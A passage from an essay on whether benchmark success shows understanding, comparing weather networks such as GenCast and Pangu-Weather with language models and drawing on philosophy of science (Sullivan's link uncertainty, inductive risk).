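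Comparing GenCast's noise to a language model's invented references is a useful warning against treating realistic detail as evidence of knowledge, but the two faults differ. An invented reference has the right form but false content, so it would pass a test that checks only form. The team found GenCast's noise because its form was wrong, which makes it closer to garbled text. A realistic storm in the wrong place is more like a false statement. In an ensemble, however, that storm is not an error if such storms appear in the right share of members. Someone who reads only one answer from a language model cannot see the range of answers it could give.

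Other faults have clearer counterparts in language models. The members of NeuralGCM's ensemble version differ too little at small scales, like a language model that gives much the same answer every time to a question with several plausible answers. A weather model that fails to show the butterfly effect responds wrongly to a small change in the starting state, as a language model does if adding the word "not" to a question leaves its answer unchanged.

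Nobody seems to have published an equally explicit argument that uses weather models to defend inferring understanding from language benchmarks. Hakim and Masanam's results could support such an argument, because they suggest that a network trained only to predict can learn dynamics that nobody programmed in. But Hakim and Masanam found this by running new experiments, and Pangu-Weather's benchmark scores alone could not have shown it.

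### Is a model of the world enough for understanding?

The argument also equates having a model of something with understanding it. The IFS solves the equations of motion and passes most consistency tests, but few people would say it understands the weather. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi use cases from the philosophy of science to question whether an internal model of the world is enough to characterise human-level understanding. If it isn't, passing every consistency test would not settle whether a language model understands.

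Another approach defines understanding by what it allows someone to do. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Sendhil Mullainathan, senior author of the orbit study, argues that researchers can test prediction but still need a test of understanding. He admits that even defining understanding was difficult. His co-author Keyon Vafa points out that Kepler's and Newton's accounts predicted the planets' motion equally well, but Newton's ideas also extended to new tasks. By that standard, Pangu-Weather's response to an isolated dip in pressure is better evidence of understanding than its RMSE.

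In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan asks instead whether people can use a network to understand the world. She argues that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it describes, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than people's inability to follow the network's workings.

She compares three networks that are equally hard to interpret. One classifies skin lesions from photographs, and extensive medical evidence already connects a mole's appearance to cancer. Another predicts diseases from patient records, but partly by using signs such as a doctor's decision to order a test. The third guessed sexual orientation from five photographs of a face. Shown one gay and one straight person, it identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones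 before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, and its accuracy did not show which of these explained the result.

On Sullivan's account, scientists could use Pangu-Weather to study large-scale waves, where theory and observations support its behaviour, but not the core of a typhoon. Hakim and Masanam similarly propose using the fast network to screen many ideas, then checking the promising ones with a numerical model, which takes more computation.

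Philosophers still dispute this account. Jensen (2026) criticises it in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe patterns in observations without deriving them from underlying laws. Sullivan later compares them, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, to highly simplified toy models, which can be scientifically useful without resembling what they describe. If that comparison holds, a network could help scientists understand the weather even if nothing inside it resembles the atmosphere.

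How much evidence is needed also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes call for stricter checks of a model against the outside world. The same benchmark score might be enough to let a language model suggest revision questions but not recommend a drug dose.
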